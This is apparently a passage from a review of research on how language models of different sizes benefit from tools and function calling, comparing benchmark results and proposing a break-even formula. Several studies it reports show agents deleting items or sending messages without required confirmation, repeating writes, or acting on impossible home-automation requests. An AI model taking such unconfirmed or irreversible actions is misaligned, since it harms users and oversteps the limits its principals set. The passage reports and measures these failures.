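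Both models did worse on nearly every level after the single call, so the difficulty lies largely in using results and keeping track, and a larger model didn't fix this. But GPT-5 is more than a year old, and stronger models may now manage the upper levels. Each level also has only five tasks, and all nine of GPT-5's failures without tools came from one task. It summarised a passage in technical words that weren't on the scorer's keyword list. Karmakar and Chatterjee blame the model, because smaller ones passed the same task, but a scorer that accepted synonyms might have passed GPT-5 too.

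### Calls that nobody asked for

Small models also often call a tool when they shouldn't. Santillana (2026), in *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, tested two small Spanish-language models for computer security, with 0.66 and 1.1 billion parameters. Some prompts mentioned a known software flaw or a shell command but needed no tool. The smaller model answered these without a call only 9% of the time, and the larger one only 17%, even after Santillana had retrained it to make calls properly. Mentioning a flaw or command seems to have been enough to trigger a call.

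The older scoring method gave credit for mentioning a tool's name, so it didn't show whether a model could call tools at all. The two models scored 0.660 and 0.650 under it. When Santillana instead required a properly formed call on six examples from the training data, the smaller model produced one every time and the larger one, before retraining, never did.

In a home, a needless call can switch on the wrong device. Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tested nine models on a working home-automation system, using device lists from a real house and a real office. Of 116 requests to control something, 39 had no correct action, for example because the device existed only at the other site. Gemma 4 E2B acted on 87.2% of these 39. Qwen3.5-0.8B returned an empty list for all 116 requests and scored 33.6%, because an empty list was the right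 answer to those 39.

Larger models weren't reliably better. Qwen3.5-2B acted on two thirds of the impossible requests. Qwen3.5-4B returned nothing for 72.7% of the possible ones. Gemma 4 12B got 95.7% of all the requests right, close to Claude Sonnet 5's 99.1%.

*CAREFUL-Bench* grew out of earlier work by Kovalenko and Redchych (2026). In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, they built EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for email, contacts, a calendar and tasks. One label on each tool records whether it only calculates, reads data, changes data in a way that can be corrected, or does something that can't be undone. Another records whether repeating the call would repeat the action. Software can then replay an agent's calls and check that the user confirmed every irreversible one, that the agent didn't send an email or make a payment twice, and that it read each record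 before changing it.

The instructions stated these rules, yet Qwen3-4B deleted items or sent messages without confirmation 94 times in the main test. Larger models also repeat writes. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a study by Li (2026) in which frontier agents repeated a write in 56% to 74% of episodes where the first attempt's outcome was still unknown or the request had arrived twice.

### How much of the weakness is format

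Software can force a model to produce valid JSON or restrict it to real device names, but that doesn't fix a wrong decision to make a call. In the home-automation test, models made 70 calls in response to impossible requests, and 53 of those calls named a real device, so a filter for invalid names would not have blocked them.

Much of what some tests report as function-calling ability is still the ability to produce the expected format. In *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, Chen, Chen and Kong (2026) studied "skills", reusable instructions that a language model writes after looking at successful runs. Adding a skill to the prompt often raises function-calling scores, but the gain may come partly from showing the model the format that the scorer expects, rather than from teaching it a better way to do the task. In their BFCL set-up, a call to `math.gcd` with the right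 numbers counted as wrong if the model wrote `function_name` instead of `name`.

Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3 models on 300 BFCL questions with different prompts, including one that only specified the format. For Qwen3-8B, a full skill raised the score by 11.3 points and the format-only prompt by 14.3. They then rescored the same answers with a more lenient checker that accepted any common name for the two fields but still rejected a wrong tool or a missing argument.

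| Qwen3 model | Score without instructions, % | Change with format-only prompt | Same change, lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 26.0 | +19.3 | +17.7 |
| 1.7B | 50.7 | +13.3 | +12.7 |
| 4B | 42.0 | +20.3 | −9.0 |
| 8B | 58.0 | +14.3 | +4.7 |
| 14B | 64.3 | +3.0 | −10.3 |

For the 4B model, the whole gain came from using the expected field names, and its calls otherwise got worse. The two smallest models kept almost all of their gain under the lenient checker. That checker doesn't repair a request with no recognisable structure, so the format prompt may have led these models to produce complete requests.

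On 1,040 questions with BFCL's official prompt, skills had no reliable advantage for the Qwen and Llama models in the main checks, though some gain remained for Gemma. The results show that a function-calling score can change by 20 points because of something a developer could fix with one line of code. These are prompt-based tests on one benchmark, so they don't rule out that skills can teach procedure elsewhere.

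### What the calling protocol costs

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, measured the "tool-use tax", their term for what a model loses by working through tool calls. They gave three models school maths problems with related but irrelevant sentences mixed in, and a calculator as the only tool. They then added the parts of function calling one at a time.

| Condition | Qwen3-4B, % correct | Qwen3-32B, % correct | GPT-4.1-mini, % correct |
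|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning, no tools | 85.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| Function-calling prompt style, no tools | 84.8 | 78.6 | 86.8 |
| Tool calls with useless results | 30.6 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Tool calls with a working calculator | 52.1 | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Tool calls that return the right answer | 89.2 | 93.4 | 82.2 |

The difference between the first two rows is the loss from the prompt format, which was large only for Qwen3-32B. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the third row to the calling protocol and the rise to the fourth to the tool. For Qwen3-4B, the drop is 54 points and the rise is 21.

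This split probably exaggerates both figures, because a calculator that returns nothing useful does more harm than the protocol alone. Together, the two steps lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 33 points, GPT-4.1-mini's by 10 and Qwen3-32B's by only 3. Most of the loss therefore came from the prompt format for Qwen3-32B and from making calls for Qwen3-4B.

The most common failure was stopping too early. In 58% of Qwen3-4B's failed runs and 70% of Qwen3-32B's, the model had made too few successful calls to finish the calculation. Zhang and colleagues trained a small program that checks, whenever the model is about to answer, whether it should take another step first. This raised Qwen3-4B's score on a held-out set of problems from 50.6% to 69.1%, and Qwen3-32B's from 73.3% to 77.0%.

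GPT-4.1-mini got 18% of problems wrong even when the tool returned the correct answer to the whole problem.

The maths problems are an unfavourable case for tools, because the models could mostly do without one. Each model could solve by reasoning alone 90% to 95% of the problems that it solved with the working calculator but not with the useless one. On questions that required searching for facts, tools lowered the models' scores by only 0.6 to 2.5 points. An agent that works with a company's records usually can't do without tools, so it has to accept any accuracy lost by using them.

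### How training produces the ability

A model learns a native format by training on example conversations that contain tool descriptions, users' requests and the correct calls, usually with a special marker before each call. It has to learn to generate the marker when a tool is needed and then write a readable call after it.

Santillana measured the first of these directly. After about 6 billion tokens of training meant to teach tool calls, the larger security model gave the marker a probability of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 at points where a call should begin. Santillana then trained it for another 3.3 hours on one GPU, using a varied mix of tool calls, conversation and worked reasoning. The probability rose above 0.99, and the share of well-formed calls on the training examples rose from 10.0% to 95.9%.

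The retrained model passed 53.6% of 238 new prompts, and its smaller sibling passed 42.8%. The sibling had learned the format from a tiny share of its training data, perhaps because about 65% of that data was code and technical text. This explanation is tentative because it rests on a single pair of models that also differ in other ways.

Kovalenko and Redchych used EffectWorld to teach small models more than the format of function calls. They trained adapters, small sets of extra weights added to an unchanged model, on correct runs and public examples of tool use. Qwen3-4B improved on every test and used about a third as many output tokens in EffectWorld.

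| Test | Before training, % | After training, % |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks like those in training | 53 | 99 |
| New kinds of office task, with distracting tools | 52 | 81 |
| Online shop with tools it had never seen | 74 | 83 |
| BFCL multi-turn | 21.9 | 26.6 |

Three smaller or weaker models, Qwen3-1.7B, Phi-4-mini and Falcon3-3B, went from between 4% and 25% on the first test to between 69% and 99%.

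Training data can also teach a model not to call tools. Public collections of tool-use examples contain many stock refusals, in which the assistant replies that it has no suitable function. An adapter trained on data with these refusals looked perfect on the office tasks but scored 31.4 on BFCL's non-live questions, compared with 88.0 for the original model. Removing the refusals brought the score back to 84.8, but a model trained without any refusals may not learn to decline. Kovalenko and Redchych got the best balance by adding examples in which the available tools almost fit the request. That adapter averaged 70.0 on BFCL, against 68.7 for the original model, and recognised irrelevant requests equally well, but it was worse at asking for confirmation.

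The model's improvement came entirely from training on correct examples. Training it to avoid particular mistakes, such as repeated or unconfirmed calls, added nothing. What it learned was also narrow. Adapters that never saw the effect labels tied the habit of confirming to particular tool names, and lost much of that habit in the online shop. None of the adapters learned to ask which person the user meant when two contacts matched. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych) also reports that these adapters made two to four times as many extra changes as before on BFCL's simulated services, which the leaderboard's score didn't reflect.

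## Which models gain from better tools

Several weaker models did worse with CRMArena's hand-written functions than with queries, but some later studies report that weaker models gain the most from better tools. Two studies of web agents, published six months apart in 2025, reached opposite conclusions.

*SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that writes its own tools for a website. An agent running GPT-4o explores the site, practises short tasks it invents, and turns each successful attempt into a Python function, which the system then tests and debugs. After 160 rounds per site, the agent could use these functions alongside ordinary clicks. On WebArena, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 22.6% to 29.8%. GPT-4o-mini, using the functions GPT-4o had produced, rose from 9.2% to 14.1%. The paper concludes that weaker agents benefit particularly, which is true in relative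 terms, since GPT-4o-mini's score grew by about half and GPT-4o's by about a third. However, GPT-4o gained more percentage points (7.2, compared with 4.9 for GPT-4o-mini).

*WALT* (Prabhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that "stronger backbones benefit more". Its system finds functions a website already has, such as searching, sorting or posting a comment, and wraps each one in a tool. On a classified-ads site, GPT-4.1 gained 1.5 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 2.7 and GPT-5-mini gained 4.0. The site had 234 tasks, so the smallest and largest gains differ by about six tasks.

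Neither study is strong evidence about model strength. Each compared two or three models, with tools from a single source.

### The same web tools with five models

In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) retested both systems with five models. They added a third set of tools, the websites' own human-written API functions, which Song and colleagues had collected for their mixed agent. The table gives success rates on WebArena without and then with the tools. The starting scores differ between columns because each system has its own browsing agent.

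| Model | Functions written by people, % | WALT's tools, % | SkillWeaver's tools, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5 → 49.9 | 52.9 → 50.9 | 39.2 → 37.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26.2 → 42.7 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 32.8 → 30.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.3 → 38.9 | 46.2 → 46.0 | 26.0 → 27.3 |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 16.6 → 31.2 | 35.3 → 40.2 | 23.6 → 22.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.1 → 22.5 | 24.4 → 28.6 | 11.0 → 13.1 |

The human-written functions helped every model. With them, GPT-5-mini doubled its score and scored higher than GPT-5 did without them. All five models also gained on VisualWebArena, a related test whose tasks involve images, but only by 3.4 to 8.2 points.

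Part of this gain comes from a poor starting point, because the browsing agent in the first column received long, repetitive page text and no screenshots. GPT-5 scored 52.9% in WALT's browser with no special tools, more than it scored in the first column with hundreds of functions.

Tools written by models gave mixed results. WALT's tools apparently came from GPT-5-mini, which Lou and colleagues inferred from the software's default setting. With these tools, the three models that had scored below GPT-5-mini without tools improved on both tests, GPT-5-mini barely changed, and GPT-5 did worse. SkillWeaver's tools came mainly from GPT-4o. GPT-5-nano was the only model clearly weaker than GPT-4o and the only one that improved on both tests. Lou and colleagues conclude that tools written by a model reliably help only models weaker than the one that wrote them.

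To test this, they had three different models write the tools. Writing tools is expensive, so they used one site for each system.

| Site and system | Author of the tools | GPT-5, % | GPT-5-mini, % | GPT-5-nano, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop administration, SkillWeaver | No tools | 43.4 | 25.3 | 9.9 |
| | GPT-4o | 42.9 | 28.6 | 12.1 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 41.8 | 29.7 | 16.5 |
| | GPT-5 | 44.5 | 31.3 | 17.6 |
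| Forum, WALT | No tools | 47.4 | 38.6 | 17.5 |
| | GPT-4o | 37.7 | 31.6 | 24.6 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 39.5 | 33.3 | 27.2 |
| | GPT-5 | 48.2 | 43.0 | 29.8 |

GPT-5-nano improved no matter which model wrote its tools. On the forum, GPT-4o's tools lowered GPT-5's score by almost ten points, while GPT-5's own tools left it about the same. Lou and colleagues chose these two sites because the effects were clearest there, so the differences are probably smaller elsewhere.

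The table also supports a simpler reading, in which stronger authors wrote better tools, which raised the scores of nearly every user, and a strong user gains only if the tools are better than what it can do by itself. Human-written functions could therefore help GPT-5 when GPT-4o's tools could not. The original SkillWeaver result doesn't fit the pattern for authors, because GPT-4o gained 7.2 points from tools based on its own work. Those functions may have helped because they stored what had worked over 160 rounds of practice, while GPT-4o had only ten steps on a test task.

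### Tools that agents don't use

Lou and colleagues sorted the tools by complexity. A simple tool opens a page, a medium one runs a search, and a complex one such as `search_and_mark_onsale` carries out a long sequence of actions for one purpose. SkillWeaver had many more complex tools than the other two sets. These complex tools often worked only when the page was in a certain state, and agents never called a large share of SkillWeaver's tools during WebArena. *WebXSkill* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that agents used only 8.2% of SkillWeaver's tools and 22.0% of WALT's.

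The human-written functions were mostly of simple or medium complexity. Agents used at least two different functions on 52% of tasks and solved 41.2% of those. They combined SkillWeaver tools on 25% of tasks and solved 27.5% of those, and combined WALT tools on 18% of tasks and solved 32.1% of those. Lou and colleagues recommend tools that together cover what users want and that leave judgement about the current page to the agent.

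All three sets of tools raised token use. The increase was largest with the human-written functions, which number 437 per site on average, compared with 88 for SkillWeaver and 8 for WALT. Only WALT's tools reduced the number of steps per task. With the human-written functions, agents took more steps than with a browser alone, because they had to search for functions and read about them. Yet these functions gave by far the largest gains in success, so taking fewer steps can't be the reason. More likely, the functions helped because they worked reliably and did what the tasks required.

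A frequently used tool may also add little. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) examined two agents trained to use tools on tasks with images and found that many of their tool calls were on tasks they could already solve without tools.

### Code search from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters

*How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (Bellam, 2026) covers a wider range of model sizes. Bellam pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses, statistical tests and success criteria before reading any results.

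The agent receives a problem report about a software project and has to name the functions that need changing. It succeeds if its first ten answers include every function that the real fix changed. Nine open models from two families attempted 500 SWE-bench tasks five times each. Every model could search the code for text, read files and list folders. The additional tools were a search that returns the ten pieces of code closest in meaning to a query, and two tools that follow links in the code, such as function calls.

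Bellam also included a placebo. It had the same tool names, arguments and output format, but the additional tools returned random functions from the same project.

| Model | Basic tools, % | With additional tools, % | Gain, points | Change with placebo, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3 | 7.2 | +5.8 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.9 | 16.6 | +7.7 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.4 | 21.4 | +10.1 | +0.8 |
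| Qwen3-8B | 15.7 | 22.5 | +6.8 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.2 | 35.4 | +7.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9 | 31.4 | +2.6 | +0.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 14.6 | 22.6 | +8.1 | −4.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 18.8 | 25.4 | +6.6 | +1.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 21.6 | 22.7 | +1.2 | −0.1 |

The tools helped every Qwen model up to 14 billion parameters. The gain at 32 billion was small and narrowly missed the criterion. Gemma 4 12B did not measurably gain, but it failed to submit any answer in more than half of its runs. The placebo helped none of the models and harmed two small ones, so the gains came from what the tools returned. Most of the benefit came from the search by meaning, which uses its own small embedding model, so the agent relied partly on that model's knowledge of code.

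Small Qwen models benefited partly because the additional tools print locations in the format the answer requires, so the model can copy them. Qwen3-4B gave at least one valid location in 44% of runs with basic tools and in 83% with the additional ones. When Bellam counted only runs with a valid location, Qwen3-4B's gain shrank to 2.4 points. However, the placebo printed the same format and didn't help, so format can't be the whole explanation.

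In this study, a 4B model with the additional tools did not match a 32B model without them, although vendors of such tools suggest that a small model with good tools can replace a large one. Over 1,250 tasks the 4B model scored 4.6 points lower, and the uncertainty was too large to rule out a gap of more than 5 points, the limit Bellam had set in advance. The gap also depended on the prompt. On the 500 main tasks, it was 7.4 points with the main prompt and 0.4 with one of two rewordings. The 14B model with the tools beat the 32B model without them, but the two had scored within a point of each other when neither had the tools.

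Bellam then looked at why the gain shrinks with model size. With basic tools, the 1.7B model's searches found all the right functions in 27% of runs, the 4B model's in 37% and the 32B model's in 63%. The additional tools raised these shares by about 24, 23 and 5 points. The 32B model already found most of what the additional tools could help it find. In a second test, where the models had only a restricted shell, the 32B model searched less well and gained 10.2 points from the same additional tools.

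Small models also made less use of what they found. Before the agent's first turn, Bellam inserted a search result containing the right functions mixed with irrelevant ones. This raised the 1.7B model's score by 6.9 points, the 4B model's by 16.4 and the 32B model's by 21.4. After adjusting for cases where each model would have found the functions anyway, Bellam estimates that the models acted on the inserted answer 9%, 24% and 40% of the time. Small models therefore have the most to gain from better search but often fail to identify the right functions when they appear.

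### Written skills and simpler commands

In products such as Claude Code, a skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent opens when a task calls for it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent program on 87 professional tasks, with and without skills written by experts. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved.

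Fifteen of the 18 used the same agent program, OpenHands. The table divides them into three groups of five by their score without skills and gives averages calculated from the published results.

| Models, by score without skills | Range without skills, % | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest five | 33.8–51.5 | 12.3 |
| Middle five | 29.7–33.5 | 18.9 |
| Weakest five | 16.0–27.5 | 16.0 |

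The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained only 4.1 points. The next weakest, MiniMax M2.7, gained 16.8 points and reached 34.9%, slightly above the 32.7% that the larger GLM 5.1 scored without skills. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, describes an earlier version of the test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 with skills (27.7%) beat Claude Opus 4.5 without them (22.0%). Comparing a small model with skills to a large one without them favours the small model, because a user can give both the same skills. GLM 5.1 with skills reached 58.4%.

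The average gain is probably larger than most users would see, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Compact and standard-length skills added about 20 points, while the most exhaustive ones added 0.7. Three of the strongest combinations scored 8 to 12 points lower when they first wrote their own skills than when they had no skills.

Lou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 turn SkillWeaver's functions into step-by-step written descriptions, then compared how well models did with each. GPT-5 did better with the descriptions than with the functions or with neither, probably because it could follow the useful steps and ignore the rest. GPT-5-nano did better with the functions. A description leaves the model to carry out the steps and decide when they apply, which a weak model may not do well.

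Willison (2026) quotes Jeremy Daer of the software company 37signals, who reports a similar pattern when agents use a web service. He says cheap models such as GPT-5-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 reliably succeed with a command-line program, while only expensive models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 can manage the raw API, and they need many more turns. The hard part is chaining calls correctly, for instance to fetch a long list page by page, wait after a service limits requests, or detect a failed login. This is one practitioner's experience, without published figures.

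*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports results for agents that operate an Android phone through a shell. Adding four command-line tools raised the success rate of GPT-5.3 Codex, the weakest model in the test, by 11.8 points in one agent program and 14.3 in another. No other combination of model and agent program changed by more than 1.4 points. One reason for the gains is that the tools handle quotation marks correctly, which models often get wrong in shell commands.

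### The break-even point again

One possible explanation for both kinds of result is that a weaker model gains from a tool when it can reliably produce the calls and the tool supplies something it lacks, but loses when the difficulty of choosing tools, chaining calls or getting the format right outweighs the tool's benefit.

The break-even calculation for the invoices needs two changes to express this. It compared steps with calls, but general agents recover from some errors, so a safer starting point is the share of tasks a model solves with general tools (a). It also assumed that the functions could do the whole job, so the new version includes the share of tasks that the specific tools would solve if an agent called them perfectly (t). If a task takes m calls and the model gets each one right with probability q, it solves about t × q^m of the tasks. The specific tools raise its score when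 t × q^m > a, or equivalently when q > (a/t)^(1/m).

| Solved with general tools (a) | Break-even q, 3 calls, tools can solve everything | Break-even q, 3 calls, tools can solve 80% | Break-even q, 6 calls, tools can solve 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 35% | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 85% | 0.95 | No gain possible | No gain possible |

A weak model still has the lower threshold, but it also has the lower q, and longer chains raise the threshold. A strong model may already do better than the tools can. The formula describes an agent that has only the specific tools. An agent that also keeps its general tools can fall back on them, so it does worse only if the extra tools distract or mislead it.

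*Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring these quantities. RCA stands for root cause analysis, which here means finding the part of an online system that caused a failure. The study used 375 deliberately caused failures in three systems of 12 to 64 small services. Four Qwen models worked either with Python and the raw measurements, or with ready-made functions and no Python. Six of the functions fetch measurements, 12 analyse them, for example by looking for anomalies, and six suggest which service caused the failure. The table gives the share of cases in which the model's first choice was the right service.

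| Model | Python, % | Data functions, % | Data and analysis, % | Data, analysis and diagnosis, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.8 | 29.3 | 59.6 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.6 | 45.2 | 49.9 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.6 | 45.0 | 63.9 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.4 | 52.7 | 64.0 | 78.0 |

The three weaker models did better with every set of functions than with Python, and Qwen3.7-Plus did worse with every set, which fits the formula. Qwen3.7-Plus already found the right service in 85.4% of cases with its own Python. The diagnosis functions' first suggestion was right in a little over 80% of its runs, so following the suggestions could not improve its score. With the diagnosis functions alone it scored 82.8%, but at less than half the cost and time of Python.

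Qwen3-8B lost 14 points when the diagnosis functions were added to its tools, although it called them in only 0.8% of runs. Its runs became longer and contained more malformed calls, which suggests that the longer tool list was the problem. The other two Qwen3 models did call the diagnosis functions but lost accuracy in other ways. Qwen3-235B often set too narrow a time window, which cut the accuracy of the functions' suggestions from 83% to 53%. Qwen3-32B rejected nearly a third of the correct suggestions. The three models failed at different parts of function calling, namely choosing a tool, filling in arguments and using a result.

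The models also had to name the type of fault, such as a full memory or a slow network. Even Qwen3.7-Plus did better at this with all the functions (49.0%) than with Python (41.4%). So a model can be strong enough to do one part of a job without a tool but still need the tool for another part.

Two earlier results also fit this pattern. In TheMCPCompany, GPT-5-mini gained from task-specific tools only when it didn't have to search for them. Qwen3Coder-30B succeeded more consistently with structured editing tools than with a shell alone.

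*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions, with and without a program that simulates chemical reactions in water. Five stronger models gained 15 to 41.5 percentage points from the tool, but Gemini 3 Flash Preview fell from 40.5% to 23.5%, mostly because of questions on which it never reached an answer. It scored 47.0% with a version of the tool that it didn't have to navigate, so the weaker model could also benefit from the simulator when the interface took less effort to use.

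A tool that supplies little can also do more harm than good. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) describes an agent program that improves its own instructions over several rounds. With Claude Haiku on C++ tasks, this process raised the success rate from 11.1% to 22.2%. When the researchers installed a tool for finding duplicated code before the process began, the rate ended at 9.3%, because the program used its rounds on the tool instead of on better instructions.

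### Why the gain often peaks in the middle

The formula may also explain why studies contradict each other. Suppose three correct calls to the better tools can solve 80% of tasks. A weak model that solves 5% with general tools and gets half its calls right would reach 10%, a gain of 5 points. A middling model that solves 35% and gets 90% of its calls right would reach 58%, a gain of 23 points. A strong model that solves 75% and gets 99% right would reach 78%, a gain of 3 points. A study comparing weak and middling models would therefore find that stronger models gain more, while a study comparing middling and strong models would find the opposite.

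In several results, the gain from better tools rises and then falls as models get stronger. In *The Tool Illusion*, the gains from human-written functions on WebArena were 12.4, 14.6, 19.6, 16.5 and 13.4 points, ordered from the weakest model to the strongest. On VisualWebArena they were 5.5, 5.9, 8.2, 4.0 and 3.4. The two tests used the same five models and similar sites, so they aren't independent, and differences of a few points could be chance. In Bellam's study the gain peaked at the 4B model, and in SkillsBench the middle group gained the most.

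Other results don't fit. In the study by Luo and colleagues, the weakest model gained the most, 44.8 points, from the data and analysis functions. In SkillsBench, MiniMax M3 and GPT-5.4 Mini started at nearly the same score with the same agent program, but MiniMax M3 gained 23.3 points and GPT-5.4 Mini gained 11.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started well below GPT-5.5, gained less than half as much. DeepSeek-R1's starting score doesn't explain its collapse with CRMArena's functions either. The formula allows for these cases because two models with the same a can have different values of q. But if researchers estimate q only after seeing the gain, the formula can explain almost any result.

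It is also unclear how merely having a tool available affects a model. Qwen3-8B did worse when Luo and colleagues added functions it hardly ever called, but in Bellam's placebo test, seven of the nine models showed no measurable loss when given extra tools that returned random code. List length may explain the difference, since Bellam added three tools to a short list and Luo and colleagues gave their model 24. Neither study varied list length separately.

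The hardest result to reconcile comes from *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), which asked 28 models to propose research ideas with and without tools. The gain from tools rose with ability across the whole range (a correlation of 0.69). The strongest quarter of the models gained 0.76 points on the test's scale, and the weakest quarter lost 0.18. Proposing research ideas may be far enough from solved that even the strongest models were still on the rising side of the curve. The kind of tool may also matter. A function like `send_payment_reminder` finishes the job, while a search returns material that the model must still turn into something useful, as in Bellam's experiment with the inserted answer. For tools like search, q should include the chance that the model uses the result well, which rises steeply with ability.
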